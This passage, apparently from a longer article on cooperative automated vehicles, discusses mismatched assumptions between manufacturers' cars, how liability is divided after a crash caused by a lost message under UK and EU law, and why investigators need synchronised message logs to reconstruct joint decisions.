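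A cooperative car also depends on cars that its manufacturer did not build. Suppose company X's cars assume that a car which grants them priority will yield until they have left the junction, while company Y's software lets a grant expire after three seconds. Each company's cars pass all of that company's tests. Then one of X's cars stalls in the junction for four seconds, and one of Y's drives into it. To prevent this, X would have to state in its safety case what it assumes about other cars, and Y would have to show that its cars meet those assumptions. If an industry standard defined what a grant commits a car to, companies would not have to check this for every pair of manufacturers.

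### Who answers for a joint decision

After a crash between two cooperating cars, investigators may find that neither did anything its designers would call wrong. In the example with the lorry, both cars went because one message was lost. The usual legal test is whether the crash would have happened without a given act or omission. Here it would not have happened if the message had arrived or if either car had waited. The test therefore implicates the radio link and both manufacturers, and gives no way to divide responsibility among them.

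Recent laws mostly settle who pays the victim. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a named company answer for how each authorised car drives itself, but a crash between two such cars still involves two companies. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A court may presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The companies then have to divide the cost among themselves, possibly with the operator of a roadside unit as a third party.

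Investigators will need better records than current rules require. The recorder that UN Regulation 157 prescribes for automated lane keeping stores events such as activation, requests for the driver to take over and emergency manoeuvres, but not radio messages. To reconstruct a joint decision, investigators need every message each car sent and received, timed by synchronised clocks, as well as the software version and any change the safety filter made. Comparing the two cars' logs would reveal the message that one sent and the other never received. Engineers could then rerun each policy with that message restored to see whether the car would have waited.

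Such a replay can show what caused the crash, but deciding who had the duty to prevent it requires a rule agreed in advance. Where cars may enter only with a grant, investigators can usually determine fault from the logs. A car that entered without a grant is at fault, and so is a car that gave one and did not yield. If both cars followed the rule and still crashed, the rule itself is at fault. If the cars exchanged learned vectors instead, the logs would not show what each car had promised.
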